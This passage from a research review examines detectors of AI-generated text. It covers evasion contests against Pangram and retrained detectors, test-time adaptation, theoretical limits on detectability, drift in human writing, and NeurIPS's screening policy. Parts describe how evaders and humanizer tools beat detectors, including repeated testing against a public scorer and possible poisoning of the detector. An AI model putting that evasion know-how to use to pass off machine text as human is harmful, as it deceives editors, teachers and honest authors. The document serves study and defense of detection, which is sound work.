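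Retraining did not solve the problem. In the third round, the small detector had a balanced accuracy of 69.3% and caught 49.2% of the machine sentences aimed at it. These figures imply that it also flagged about 11% of the human sentences.

Evasion became harder, and some approaches that had worked in earlier rounds stopped working. The evader needed 10 attempts to get past Pangram, 15 to beat the retrained detector in the second round and 35 in the third. Each count comes from a single search, and the first is for a different detector, so they don't establish a rate of increase. In terms of Hardt and colleagues' model, each round of retraining raised the effort needed to pass, but 35 attempts still take little effort when software makes them.

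Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare 100 rewrites of each kind with their originals, looking for invented and missing content. Most of the rewrites kept the substance, and those that lost more of it were not noticeably more likely to pass, so leaving things out doesn't explain how the rewrites evaded detection.

### Test-time adaptation

Ren and colleagues propose an alternative that lets developers act after evaders have submitted their texts. The developers collect a batch of submissions, adjust the detector to it, and only then decide which texts to flag. This is a form of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a detector using the unlabelled texts it has to judge.

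The method relies on machine texts resembling one another, even after rewriting. Ren and colleagues give the example of two professors who asked their students to admit to forbidden chatbot use. An unusually large share of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize", which suggested that many students had used a chatbot to write the apology, a conclusion that a single reply could not have supported.

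The developers need two sets of texts: some that people are known to have written, and the unlabelled batch. They look for a classifier that puts all the known human texts on the human side while putting as few of the batch texts there as possible:

minimise P(human verdict | text from the batch)

subject to P(human verdict | known human text) = 1

Suppose a journal has 100 abstracts it knows people wrote and 100 new submissions. People wrote 40 of the submissions, a chatbot wrote 20, and the other 40 are chatbot texts that someone rewrote to evade detection. The journal doesn't know this breakdown. It considers three rules.

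| Basis of the rule | Known human texts classified as human | Batch texts classified as human |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Sentence rhythm | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Vocabulary | 70 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

The punctuation rule separates human text from ordinary chatbot text perfectly, so a detector trained before the evasion began might well use it. But it classifies all 40 rewritten texts as human. The vocabulary rule classifies the fewest submissions as human, but it breaks the constraint by misclassifying 30 known human texts. That leaves the sentence rhythm rule, which classifies only 40 submissions as human.

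Any acceptable rule will classify at least 40 submissions as human. The 40 human submissions resemble the known human texts, so a rule that classifies all the known texts as human will classify those submissions as human too. It reaches the minimum only if it flags every machine text. Ren and colleagues prove the general version of this result, which holds for any share of machine text in the batch, even if someone designed that text to fool the detector.

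Real detectors have far too many possible rules to compare one by one, so the researchers use an algorithm that repeats two steps. It estimates how many of the batch texts are human, then sets aside that number of the most human-looking texts and retrains the classifier with the rest labelled as machine-written. In the example, an estimate of 40 would leave 60 texts labelled as machine-written. The improved classifier gives a better estimate in the next round.

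This approach caught 93.3% of the text that had defeated Pangram, although it classified sentences rather than abstracts, as Pangram did. In the last round of the contest, it caught 99% and had a balanced accuracy of 94.4%. For text from language models that ordinary detectors had not trained on, its detection rates were close to or above those of detectors trained on labelled text from the same model.

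These figures imply that the adapted detector wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences in the last round, nearly the same share as the ordinary detector, so almost all of the improvement came from catching more machine text. A 10% false positive rate would be far too high to justify accusing anyone. Combining scores from all the sentences in a paper would probably reduce the errors, and developers could set a stricter threshold than the 0.5 used here, but the reported figures don't show how much machine text the detector would then catch.

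The researchers also tested the two detectors differently. The evader attacked the ordinary detector directly. For the adaptive detector, the evader attacked a version with a fixed batch and succeeded. The researchers then added the new evading text to the batch, updated the detector and measured its accuracy, but they did not test the updated detector against a new attack.

Ren and colleagues expect a constantly changing detector to be harder to attack than the fixed versions in their experiment. The benefit of updating depends largely on when people receive their verdicts. A conference could adapt its detector after the submission deadline, when authors can no longer change their papers to evade it. But if a public website returns a score within seconds, an evader can test a text against the updated detector and revise it again.

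### Where test-time adaptation could fail

The mathematical guarantee assumes that some classifier can separate human text from every kind of machine text in the batch. In these experiments, detectors trained on labelled examples of the right kind came close to this, even for single sentences. If machine text became indistinguishable from human text, adapting to a batch wouldn't help.

The batches in the main experiment were also favourable because machine text made up 75% of the sentences, probably far more than most journals or schools receive. When the researchers varied the amounts, relatively little evading text was enough to beat the ordinary detector clearly, but even these batches contained 5,000 human sentences. A large conference or a detection company could easily collect that many, whereas a teacher with 30 essays would have much less text.

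The evading texts in a batch also need to have something in common. Most batches in the contest contained text rewritten in only a few ways. If 40 people each found a different way, one rule might not catch them all, and the classifier would have only one example of each to learn from.

A single rewritten text is therefore hard to catch. If people had written 79 of the 100 submissions, a chatbot had written 20, and only one were a rewritten text, the punctuation rule would classify 80 submissions as human and the rhythm rule 79. One human author with an unusual rhythm could produce the same difference, so the developers would have no good reason to prefer the better rule based on this batch. Test-time adaptation mostly threatens people who use a popular humanizer, because other people's submissions rewritten with the same tool help expose theirs.

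The known human texts must also resemble the human texts in the batch. If they don't, training rewards the detector for flagging unfamiliar human writing, since that reduces the number of batch texts it classifies as human. Ren and colleagues ran five tests in which detectors judged a different kind of writing from the one they started with, such as recipes instead of news. The adapted detectors recognised only 13% to 67% of the human texts as human, and ordinary detectors did worse, at 10% to 24%. The researchers attribute part of this bias to having more machine than human text for training. The AUROC of the adapted detectors was still between 0.86 and 0.97, so a better threshold would have avoided some of the errors.

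Finally, anyone who can add texts to the batch can influence the detector. Ren and colleagues warn that the method may be vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone deliberately submits texts to distort what a classifier learns, but they didn't test this. Most evaders have no interest in damaging a detector. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) notes that students and spammers only want to pass. A company that sells a humanizer might gain more from making a rival's detector unreliable.

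Even without manipulation, the detector's verdict on a text depends partly on what other people submitted that week, which would be hard to justify to someone who denies having used AI.

### Unfamiliar humanizers and targeted attacks

In *DAMAGE*, Masrour and colleagues claim that a detector trained on some humanizers also recognises the output of others, and that this is enough for it to withstand an attack aimed at the detector itself. In their test, the detector caught one such attack 93% of the time. Ren and colleagues' results support the first claim better than the second.

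Training on several kinds of evasion seems to make a detector more robust in general, which would explain why the evader needed more attempts in each round. But a single failed attack, like that of Masrour and colleagues, doesn't rule out success after more attempts. The evader in the three-round contest kept revising its approach until it worked.

The contest doesn't refute the specific result in *DAMAGE*. *DAMAGE* tested a detector well over a hundred times larger than the small ones in the later rounds, and tested it on student essays, not scientific abstracts. But Pangram's commercial detector also failed against targeted text, even though the company had by then had more than a year to build on *DAMAGE*. A low miss rate on humanizers that a detector has not trained on is useful evidence about students who buy a standard tool, but weak evidence about someone who can test against the detector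 repeatedly.

### Lessons from spam and bots

Some researchers conclude from this cycle that detection is hopeless, because an evader can repeat the same attack on each new detector. Thorat and Caines (*DACTYL*, 2025) take the concern seriously but point out that other fields, such as cybersecurity, have faced similar arms races for years. They think developers should aim for a detector that works for a reasonable time, monitor it after release and look for its weaknesses before attackers find them.

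One set of experiments suggests that better training can extend a detector's useful life. The experiments compared two ways of training classifiers on the same collection, which included machine text written in imitation of human examples. The standard method fits each text's score to its label, while the other trains the classifier to score machine texts higher than human ones. The standard classifiers did slightly better on text like the training data. On a different collection of student essays, the best of them caught 85.7% of machine essays but also flagged 91.4% of human ones. The best classifier trained by ranking caught 84.2% of machine essays and flagged only 0.66% of human ones. This tested the classifiers on unfamiliar essays, but not against an evader responding to the detector.

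*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes three waves of social bots, which are automated accounts that imitate people. Early bots had few followers and obvious signs of automation. The second wave was more convincing because the bots had more followers and no longer repeated the same messages. Researchers built a classifier to detect them, which worked at first but failed on a third wave that appeared from 2016. In one study, social platforms had removed 60% of older bots but only 5% of newer ones, and volunteers recognised 91% of the older bots but only 24% of the newer ones.

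Many bot hunters responded by looking for groups of accounts that behaved in suspiciously similar ways, instead of judging each account separately. By 2018, new detectors of this kind outnumbered new ones that judged individual accounts. Test-time adaptation applies much the same idea to prose. Cresci noted in 2020 that researchers had hardly explored methods that look for patterns across groups of unlabelled texts.

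The race continued after this shift. Cresci observes that defenders were usually late, because they began work on a new detector only after a new kind of bot had caused trouble, and that the influence of bots did not seem to decline. Three years later, *Social Bots* (2023) still predicted that bots would keep evolving and returning until new methods screened them out. Bot detection therefore supports Thorat and Caines's claim that a field can keep working under these conditions, but it gives little reason to expect the defenders to win.

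The comparison holds best for people who produce machine text in bulk, such as sellers of fake reviews or operators of content farms. Like bot operators, they need volume, which gives a detector many similar texts to compare. They may also have to include something that reveals what they're doing. Hardt and colleagues note that a spammer trying to spread a malicious link has to include the link in the message.

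Group methods work much less well on a single student essay, which needs no link or network of accounts and may resemble nothing else in the batch. They can also mistake people for machines when the people behave alike, as Cresci reports for highly coordinated human users. Students who answer the same question from the same textbook may write alike too.

Spam filters also get feedback that AI-text detectors lack. Email users mark unwanted messages and move good ones out of the spam folder, which gives operators a steady supply of labelled examples. As Ren and colleagues point out, a company like Pangram doesn't know who really wrote the texts its customers submit. It can generate labelled machine text, but it can't confirm most of its verdicts on real submissions. It may therefore not learn that evaders have beaten its detector until someone outside the company tests it.

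## Whether human and machine writing can always be told apart

If a model wrote exactly as people do, neither retraining nor test-time adaptation would help a detector recognise its text. Current chatbots are far from writing that way, and most of the failures described so far involve detectors that hadn't been trained on the right kind of text. But human writing also changes, and developers have very little recent text that they know people wrote.

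### The limit set by overlap

Suppose people and a model could each produce only three essays, with these probabilities.

| Essay | Probability from a person | Probability from the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Any of the essays could come from either source, so even a detector that knew the whole table would make mistakes. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sources are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of texts:

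TV = max over all sets E of |M(E) − H(E)|

M(E) is the chance that a machine text falls in the set E, and H(E) is the chance that a human text does. In the example, the largest difference is 0.2, for the set containing only essay C. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

A detector in effect chooses a set E of texts to flag. Its detection rate is M(E) and its false positive rate is H(E), so its balanced accuracy is

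½ × [M(E) + 1 − H(E)] = ½ + ½ × [M(E) − H(E)] ≤ (1 + TV) ÷ 2

When the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, no detector can exceed 60% accuracy. Flagging only essay C reaches this limit, since it catches 40% of machine essays and clears 80% of human ones, an average of 60%. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the limit depends on the texts, not the classifier. A better algorithm can get closer to the limit but can't exceed it.

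Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit for AUROC. Because M(E) − H(E) is at most TV, the detection rate can never exceed the false positive rate plus TV. AUROC is the area under a graph of the detection rate against the false positive rate, inside a square of area 1. The limit cuts a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV from the square's upper left corner, which leaves

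AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)² ÷ 2 = ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

| TV | Highest balanced accuracy | Highest AUROC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 94.5% | 0.994 | 90% |

As the last column shows, a detector can catch 90% of machine text while flagging 1% of human text only if the two sources barely overlap.

### The argument that better models will be undetectable

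The formulas don't give the size of TV for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate human text more closely, which would shrink TV and make detection harder.

They supported this assumption with two experiments. In the first, they trained small networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and the larger of these networks came closer to the source. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text. Nobody can calculate TV directly for real prose, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴¹⁰ passages of 300 tokens, so the researchers sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups. The estimated distance fell as the models grew, but this method misses any difference between tokens in the same group.

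GPT-2 is also a base model, and there is a theoretical reason to expect base models to produce text close to human writing. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind current chatbots. It proves that training such a network to predict the next token as well as possible makes its output nearly indistinguishable from its training text, for any detector up to a chosen size that examines a limited stretch of tokens. If a detector could find a difference, someone could use it to correct the model's probabilities and improve its predictions of the training text. So when such corrections can barely improve a model, these detectors can barely distinguish its output from the training text.

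The guarantee covers only base-model training, and only when the model is larger than the detector. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that commercial detectors mostly classify base-model text as human. Instruction tuning aims instead to produce answers that people prefer, and a company can make a chatbot much more capable without making its prose more human. Sadasivan and colleagues' assumption is therefore plausible for base models but doesn't follow for chatbots.

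### More text gives more evidence

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that small differences between human and machine writing become easier to detect with more text. Suppose a feature occurs in 60% of machine sentences and 40% of human ones. A detector that flags every sentence with the feature has a balanced accuracy of 60%. Given several independent sentences from one source, the detector can flag the source if more than half of them have the feature.

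| Sentences | Accuracy by majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, as long as human and machine writing differ at all, a detector can reach any AUROC below 1 given enough independent samples. The number needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. If the original difference were halved, so that the feature occurred in 55% of machine sentences and 45% of human ones, the detector would need about 100 sentences instead of 25 to be right about 85% of the time.

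An accuracy of 85% is still too low to justify accusing anyone. To keep false positives below 1% with 25-sentence texts, the detector would have to flag only those in which at least 17 sentences have the feature. It would then catch 27% of machine texts. A real detector combines many features, so it needs less text than this example suggests.

In the researchers' own experiments, mostly with models that are now old, several detectors improved from near chance to an AUROC of around 0.9 as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. A simple classifier's AUROC also rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two texts from the same source together. If the scores were normally distributed, a second independent text should raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the experiment probably contributed.

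The sentences in a real essay aren't independent, because they share an author, a subject and a genre. Suppose people use the feature in 40% of their sentences on average, but individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About a quarter of people would then use it in more than half of their sentences. The majority rule would wrongly flag most of these writers, and longer samples would make these errors more likely.

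Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to sentences that depend on one another and found that detection then requires more sentences. The extension assumes that a text divides into independent groups of sentences, such as passages on different topics. This assumption may not hold for a single essay, because a writer's personal habits appear across topics. Schnell notes that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that its error doesn't necessarily fall to zero.

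The reply works best for a source that produces a lot of varied text, such as Chakraborty and colleagues' example of a social media account with many posts. But a student's 500-word essay has only about 25 sentences, all on one subject.

### Present chatbots remain easy to separate

Nobody can calculate TV for real prose, but any detector's detection rate minus its false positive rate gives a lower bound. Detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on a model version's own rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of rewrites at a 1% false positive rate. The TV between the human abstracts and a typical version's rewrites is therefore at least about 0.99. For Muse-Glimmer, the hardest version to detect, it is at least about 0.96.

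Single sentences contain much less evidence, yet Ren and colleagues' detectors almost always exceeded 89% balanced accuracy on sentences from the model they were trained on. By the first formula, 89% accuracy requires a TV of at least 0.78. The researchers also found that people have trouble telling these sentences from human ones, so prose can seem human to a reader and still differ clearly from human prose statistically.

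These results make distribution shift the best explanation for most of the failures. Detectors trained on earlier versions missed most of GPT-5's rewrites, but detectors trained on those rewrites caught practically all of them. They would have struggled if the rewrites had been nearly human, so GPT-5's writing had probably just moved away from that of older models. Ren and colleagues could also separate text rewritten to evade detection from human text almost perfectly once they had suitable training data.

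Overlap between human and machine writing is a more likely cause of missed detections when a model only polishes human text. In Nakajima and Mizuno's smaller experiments, even detectors trained on the right version typically missed about a quarter of the polished abstracts. A polished abstract may keep many of its author's sentences, which no detector should be able to identify as machine-written.

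All these estimates describe one kind of human text and one way of using a model. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist revising a paragraph write very differently. Machine writing has no single distribution either, because a model's output depends on its version, instructions and later editing. A general-purpose detector has to separate every likely kind of human text from every likely kind of machine text, so the most similar pair matters more than the average one.

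Schnell illustrates this with two studies of exam essays. In a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI assistance made them look more human. Yang Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, built detectors specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays, which were nearly perfect and showed no bias against non-native writers. Both results can be right, because Jiang and colleagues trained their detectors on the kind of writing they had to classify.

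### What real convergence would look like

A single detector's failure doesn't prove that human and machine writing have become the same. The detector may have been trained on too few examples or the wrong text, or its network may have been too small, and a better detector might still find a difference.

Stronger evidence that a model's writing can't be told apart from human writing would come from detectors trained on plenty of that model's text and tested on the same genre. If several kinds of detector did little better than chance, and neither more training data nor longer passages helped, the remaining difference would probably be too small to use. The human texts would also have to be reliably labelled, because machine text mislabelled as human would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

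Muse-Glimmer, the most recent of the 23 versions, was also the hardest to tell apart from human writing, but one version doesn't establish a trend. Repeating the test on each new model would show whether human and machine writing are converging.

People could also deliberately make machine writing converge with human writing. Ren and colleagues mention several groups training models specifically to get past detectors such as Pangram, but leave open whether a model can fully match human writing, which varies between tasks and changes over time.

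### Drift in human writing

To measure how changes in human writing affect detectors, researchers need recent texts that people definitely wrote. Ren and colleagues instead used human abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. They trained small detectors on abstracts from 2010 and machine-written counterparts, as if chatbots had become common just after 2010 and left developers no later human text to train on. They then tested the detectors on sentences from abstracts published up to 2020.

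The detectors' false positive rate rose from 14.1% on human sentences from 2010 to 26.6% on those from 2020, although writers had no chatbots to use in either year. One possible reason is that current models were trained on recent text, so they use words and cover subjects that appear in human writing from 2020 but were rare in 2010. A different mix of scientific fields may also explain some of the increase.

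Drift also affects estimates of how widely people use AI. Many studies measure AI use across a whole collection of texts with another method by Liang and colleagues. This method produced the estimate mentioned earlier, that models had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, but it gave only 2.3% for human abstracts from 2010. A researcher who didn't know the dates could have mistaken ten years of ordinary change in writing for the spread of chatbots.

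The same problem may already affect current estimates. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on 2020 data and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. Ordinary detectors estimated an increase in AI use more than three times as large as the estimate from a detector that used test-time adaptation. The true increase is unknown, but the estimate from Pangram, a large commercial detector, was close to the lower one. Pangram may therefore have remained accurate despite the drift so far, perhaps because it was trained on many more kinds of human writing.

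### The shortage of recent human text

Developers would normally correct for drift by training on newer human text, but almost anything published since late 2022 could be partly machine-written. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that models had helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. A developer who labelled all such abstracts as human would train the detector to classify some machine text as human.

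Filtering the collection with an existing detector doesn't solve the problem. The detector would remove the human texts it misclassifies, which are the ones most needed for its training, and keep the machine texts it misses.

Developers can pay people to write new texts. Ren and colleagues report that they know of no other solution, and neither do the prominent companies they spoke to. This is expensive, and developers have to make sure the writers don't use a chatbot. People may also write differently for a detection company than they do in their own essays, emails or research papers, so the new texts could introduce another distribution shift.

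### Whether people now write more like models

Human writing could also move towards machine writing if people pick up habits from chatbots. Published text has changed in that direction, but much of the change may come from people using chatbots to write it. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared more than 37,000 papers on language processing from the two years before and after ChatGPT's release. The style changes broadly matched those a model made when editing human passages, and the study attributes many of them to growing use of such models. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) also links the release to a sharp drop in how much the complexity of online writing varies.

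Unscripted speech is better evidence, since people can't paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed about 825,000 podcast episodes, in a dataset they later extended to April 2026. They estimated how often people would have used a word without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before its release.

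In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that early versions of ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate shift towards some of these words in unscripted speech, but cautions that they may already have been spreading for other reasons.

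An experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives more direct evidence that talking with a chatbot changes people's word choice. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment lasted one session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

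People can also move away from chatbot style. Use of "delve" in the podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology and 30% below it in business. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI. OpenAI's newer models also use it much less. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than expected.

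Adopting a few words from chatbots probably makes little difference to a detector that uses many features. The risk of false accusations would be greater if people also adopted chatbots' sentence patterns, which the podcast study didn't measure. A direct test would compare a detector's false positive rates on unassisted writing from before and after 2022, by similar people doing similar tasks. That test needs recent writing verified as unassisted, which developers lack.

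## Keeping a detector valid in use

Few schools or journals can commission thousands of verified human texts, but any of them can check whether a detector still works on the kind of writing they receive. They need to do so when the detector's version, its threshold or that writing changes.

### Accuracy figures for a withdrawn product

Pangram retired version 3.3.2 of its detector on 30 September 2026, after about four and a half months in use. NeurIPS had used that version to reject papers. By November, Desai and colleagues were testing version 4.1.

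The model card by Masrour and colleagues still gives a miss rate of 0.00% for academic writing, while Nakajima and Mizuno found that the detector missed almost 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Both figures describe a version that is no longer sold, so an editor who applied either one to version 4.1 would be guessing.

Customers had already faced one forced change that year. In a migration guide, Pangram told them to switch to the version 3 interface if they wanted automated access after 1 April 2026.

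Retirement also makes old verdicts hard to contest. An author whose paper a journal rejected in June can't have it rechecked with the same version in October, and a different verdict from a newer version wouldn't show what the old one got wrong. The journal therefore needs to record the version, date, threshold and score behind each verdict, and the exact text it submitted to the detector.

The exact text tested matters because a detector can classify a passage differently on its own and in context. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) reports that a reader accused him of using AI in an old essay. Pangram labelled one section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written, but labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as entirely human, both with high confidence. When deBoer split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those as human too.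 He says no language model wrote or edited any of the essay.

### When to retest and on what

Nakajima and Mizuno argue that an institution should decide whether to retest a detector based on which models have appeared since the last check, not how much time has passed. Their results support this, since most releases did little harm to the detector's performance but two made it collapse. A yearly check could leave a journal with a failed detector for months. The journal should also retest when the vendor updates the detector, because an update can change verdicts even if no new model has appeared.

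A sample of the new model's writing can give an early warning if its vocabulary differs sharply from that of earlier models, but testing the detector directly takes little work. If a journal has the new model rewrite 100 of the journal's old abstracts and the detector catches 27, the true detection rate is probably between 19% and 37%, which is precise enough to reveal a failure like the one with GPT-5.

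Measuring the false positive rate takes many more texts. To be 95% confident that a detector flags less than 0.5% of human writing, an institution needs to test it on about 600 human texts and get no false flags. It can reuse texts from before ChatGPT, though they become less representative as human writing changes.

The test set should keep text from older models, since people still use them and a detector updated for new models can become worse at detecting old ones. It also needs machine text that imitates human writing, because Epoch AI found that Pangram missed a quarter of the scientific imitations but none of the plain machine texts. Humanized text should come from more than one tool, because the results for StealthGPT and Undetectable AI differed so much. If a school allows chatbots to polish writing, its test set also needs human texts polished that way.

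The institution should look at each group separately, because an average can hide a model whose text the detector mostly misses. Pangram 3.3.2, for example, missed most of Muse-Glimmer's text.

A second detector can help check a flag. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an open detector flagged 1,593 of 20,100 web pages from the control period, and Pangram 4 flagged two different pages. Requiring both detectors to agree would have removed every false flag. This requirement would also let more machine text through, particularly humanized text, on which *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found little agreement between Pangram and GPTZero.

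### How many flags are right

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 abstracts, and the newest model has rewritten 200 of them. The table applies the error rates that Nakajima and Mizuno measured to this case, with Muse-Glimmer as the newest model. The side-by-side screens run one detector for each of the 23 model versions, while the pooled screen runs one detector trained on all 23.

| | Side by side, separate thresholds | Side by side, one threshold | Pooled | Pangram 3.3.2 |
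|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites caught, of 200 | 197 | 167 | 132 | 40 |
| Rewrites missed | 3 | 33 | 68 | 160 |
| Human abstracts wrongly flagged, of 800 | 95 | 9 | 6 | fewer than 1 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | **67%** | **95%** | **95%** | **over 99%** |

With separate thresholds, the side-by-side screen produces 292 flags, of which 197 are correct. The pooled screen produces about 139 flags, of which about 132 are correct.

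The two kinds of error harm different people. The first screen forces 95 authors who wrote their own abstracts to contest a verdict or lose a publication. The pooled screen reduces that number to six, but it passes 68 rewritten abstracts to editors and reviewers who assume the text reflects what its authors meant. Honest authors competing for the same space also lose something without knowing it.

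The share of right flags also depends on how common machine text is:

share of flags that are right = p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of submissions that a model wrote, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. If the model had rewritten only 20 of the 1,000 abstracts, the share of flagged abstracts that were rewrites would fall to 14% for the side-by-side screen with separate thresholds and 63% for the pooled one. It would fall because there would be more human abstracts to flag by mistake and fewer rewrites to catch, even though neither detector had become worse.

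### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide how many false accusations it can tolerate before it compares products. They call this limit a policy cap. With a cap of 0.5%, the institution sets each detector's threshold so that it flags no more than one human text in 200, then compares how much machine text each detector catches.

A cap applies the same standard to every product and genre, so nobody has to interpret scores that can mean different things in each. In the economists' study, for example, the threshold that suited Pangram best was far lower for restaurant reviews than for novels. With a cap of 0.5%, the economists found that only Pangram met the cap without losing much of its ability to detect machine text, while the free RoBERTa detector became useless.

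A small sample of human texts can't reliably show whether a detector meets the cap on false positives. With 200 texts, a 0.5% cap allows one false flag, and a detector whose true false positive rate is 1.5% would still pass about one time in five.

The economists recommend a strict cap for education, partly because they think a cautious detector is unlikely to flag students who have used an AI tool to correct their writing. The later Notre Dame study casts doubt on that. Pangram met the strictest possible cap on abstracts from before ChatGPT but flagged most of them once Gemini had edited them. For recent abstracts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 only lowered the share of edited abstracts flagged from 85% to 80%.

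Before accusing anyone, a school that permits such editing should therefore include edited human texts in the sample it uses to set the cap. It may find that no threshold catches enough ghostwriting without also flagging those texts.

Jabarian and Imas don't expect their rankings to last. They call for routine public audits, like the stress tests regulators run on banks, so institutions can reset their thresholds before evasion becomes widespread.

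### The NeurIPS position paper track

*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes a detector in use in unusual detail. The track publishes papers that argue for a view. Its rules required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and required authors to declare any use of it.

Pangram 3.3.2 divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window that scores above 0.75. The paper's overall score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 100% doesn't mean a model wrote every word. Of 969 submissions, 273 scored 100%. The track's chairs found this surprisingly high and looked for other explanations. All 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, scored below 50%.

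The chairs then switched to windows of about 100 words, so that a few machine-written sentences were less likely to get a whole page flagged. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The change also made the screen more likely to miss real violations. All ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the test scored 100% with the original windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the smaller ones.

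| Outcome | Score | Other evidence | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90% or more | None needed | 77 |
| Rejected | 80% or more | Several papers by a lone author, at least one of them above this score, or a co-author with another rejected paper | 79 |
| Rejected | 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 |
| Asked for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

In total, the chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%), normally without appeal. For another 123 (12.7%), authors had until 15 June to show that they had developed the content without AI and checked the final text. The chairs asked for a version history with a checkpoint from before the AI edits. The account appeared before that deadline, so it does not include the outcome of the appeals or any replies from authors.

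The evidence is weakest on permitted editing. The chairs had GPT-5.5 edit passages from ten older papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits as AI-generated, even when the wording changed a lot. But no flags in ten tries is compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 26%. The Notre Dame researchers found much higher rates for edited abstracts, though they used an earlier version of Pangram, a lower threshold and instructions that went beyond copy-editing.

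Scoring a whole paper instead of a short abstract gives authors some protection, because one odd passage can't bring the score to 90%. A paper could still reach 90% if its author's ordinary style resembles a chatbot's throughout. The appeal procedure would be hardest on such an author, since someone who never used AI has no "pre-AI" checkpoint and may not have saved drafts.

Whether the policy was sensible is a separate matter from whether the flags were right. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, divides authors into three types. Type A authors think and write for themselves, type B authors leave much of both to AI, and type C authors have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A good detector flags types B and C about equally and almost never flags type A. The chance that a flagged paper comes from type B is then roughly

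P(type B | flag) ≈ share of type B ÷ (share of type B + share of type C)

Nobody knows the real shares of type B and type C authors. If 40% are type B and 20% are type C, the chance that a flagged author is type B is two thirds. If rejecting a type C author is twice as bad as letting a type B author through, rejection is worthwhile only when that chance exceeds two thirds, so the conference is exactly on the boundary. With 25% type C authors instead, the chance falls to 62% and a flag alone does not justify rejection.

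NeurIPS avoids this calculation by also forbidding what type C authors do. The chairs argue that reviewers can't tell careful users of AI from careless ones, and that those who choose to use it heavily should have to prove they were careful. Jessica worries that such screening rewards authors for avoiding dashes and stock phrases rather than for thinking harder, but she considers the large number of questionable papers the bigger threat for now.

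### Whether a verdict is evidence of misconduct

The reason to treat a verdict as evidence is that the best detectors rarely flag human writing. In the three largest tests from 2026 mentioned earlier, Pangram wrongly flagged 3 of about 35,000 human texts. A detector with so few false positives can be informative even if it misses most machine text.

Pangram 3.3.2 caught only 20% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. If one abstract in ten were such a rewrite, and the true false positive rate were 0.11%, the top of the 95% confidence interval in Nakajima and Mizuno's test, about 95% of flagged abstracts would still be rewrites. Few other kinds of evidence available to an editor are as strong, and a reader's sense that something sounds like a chatbot certainly isn't. Refusing to use this evidence also harms people, including students who do their own work and compete for grades with those who don't.

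Opponents reply that this is evidence about wording, while misconduct usually depends on more than that. A detector may flag a student who only had a chatbot polish an essay, and clear one who had it write the whole essay and then used an effective humanizer. It may also clear a student who takes every idea from a chatbot but writes the prose without it. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 correctly judged the prose to be human in 96% of such texts.

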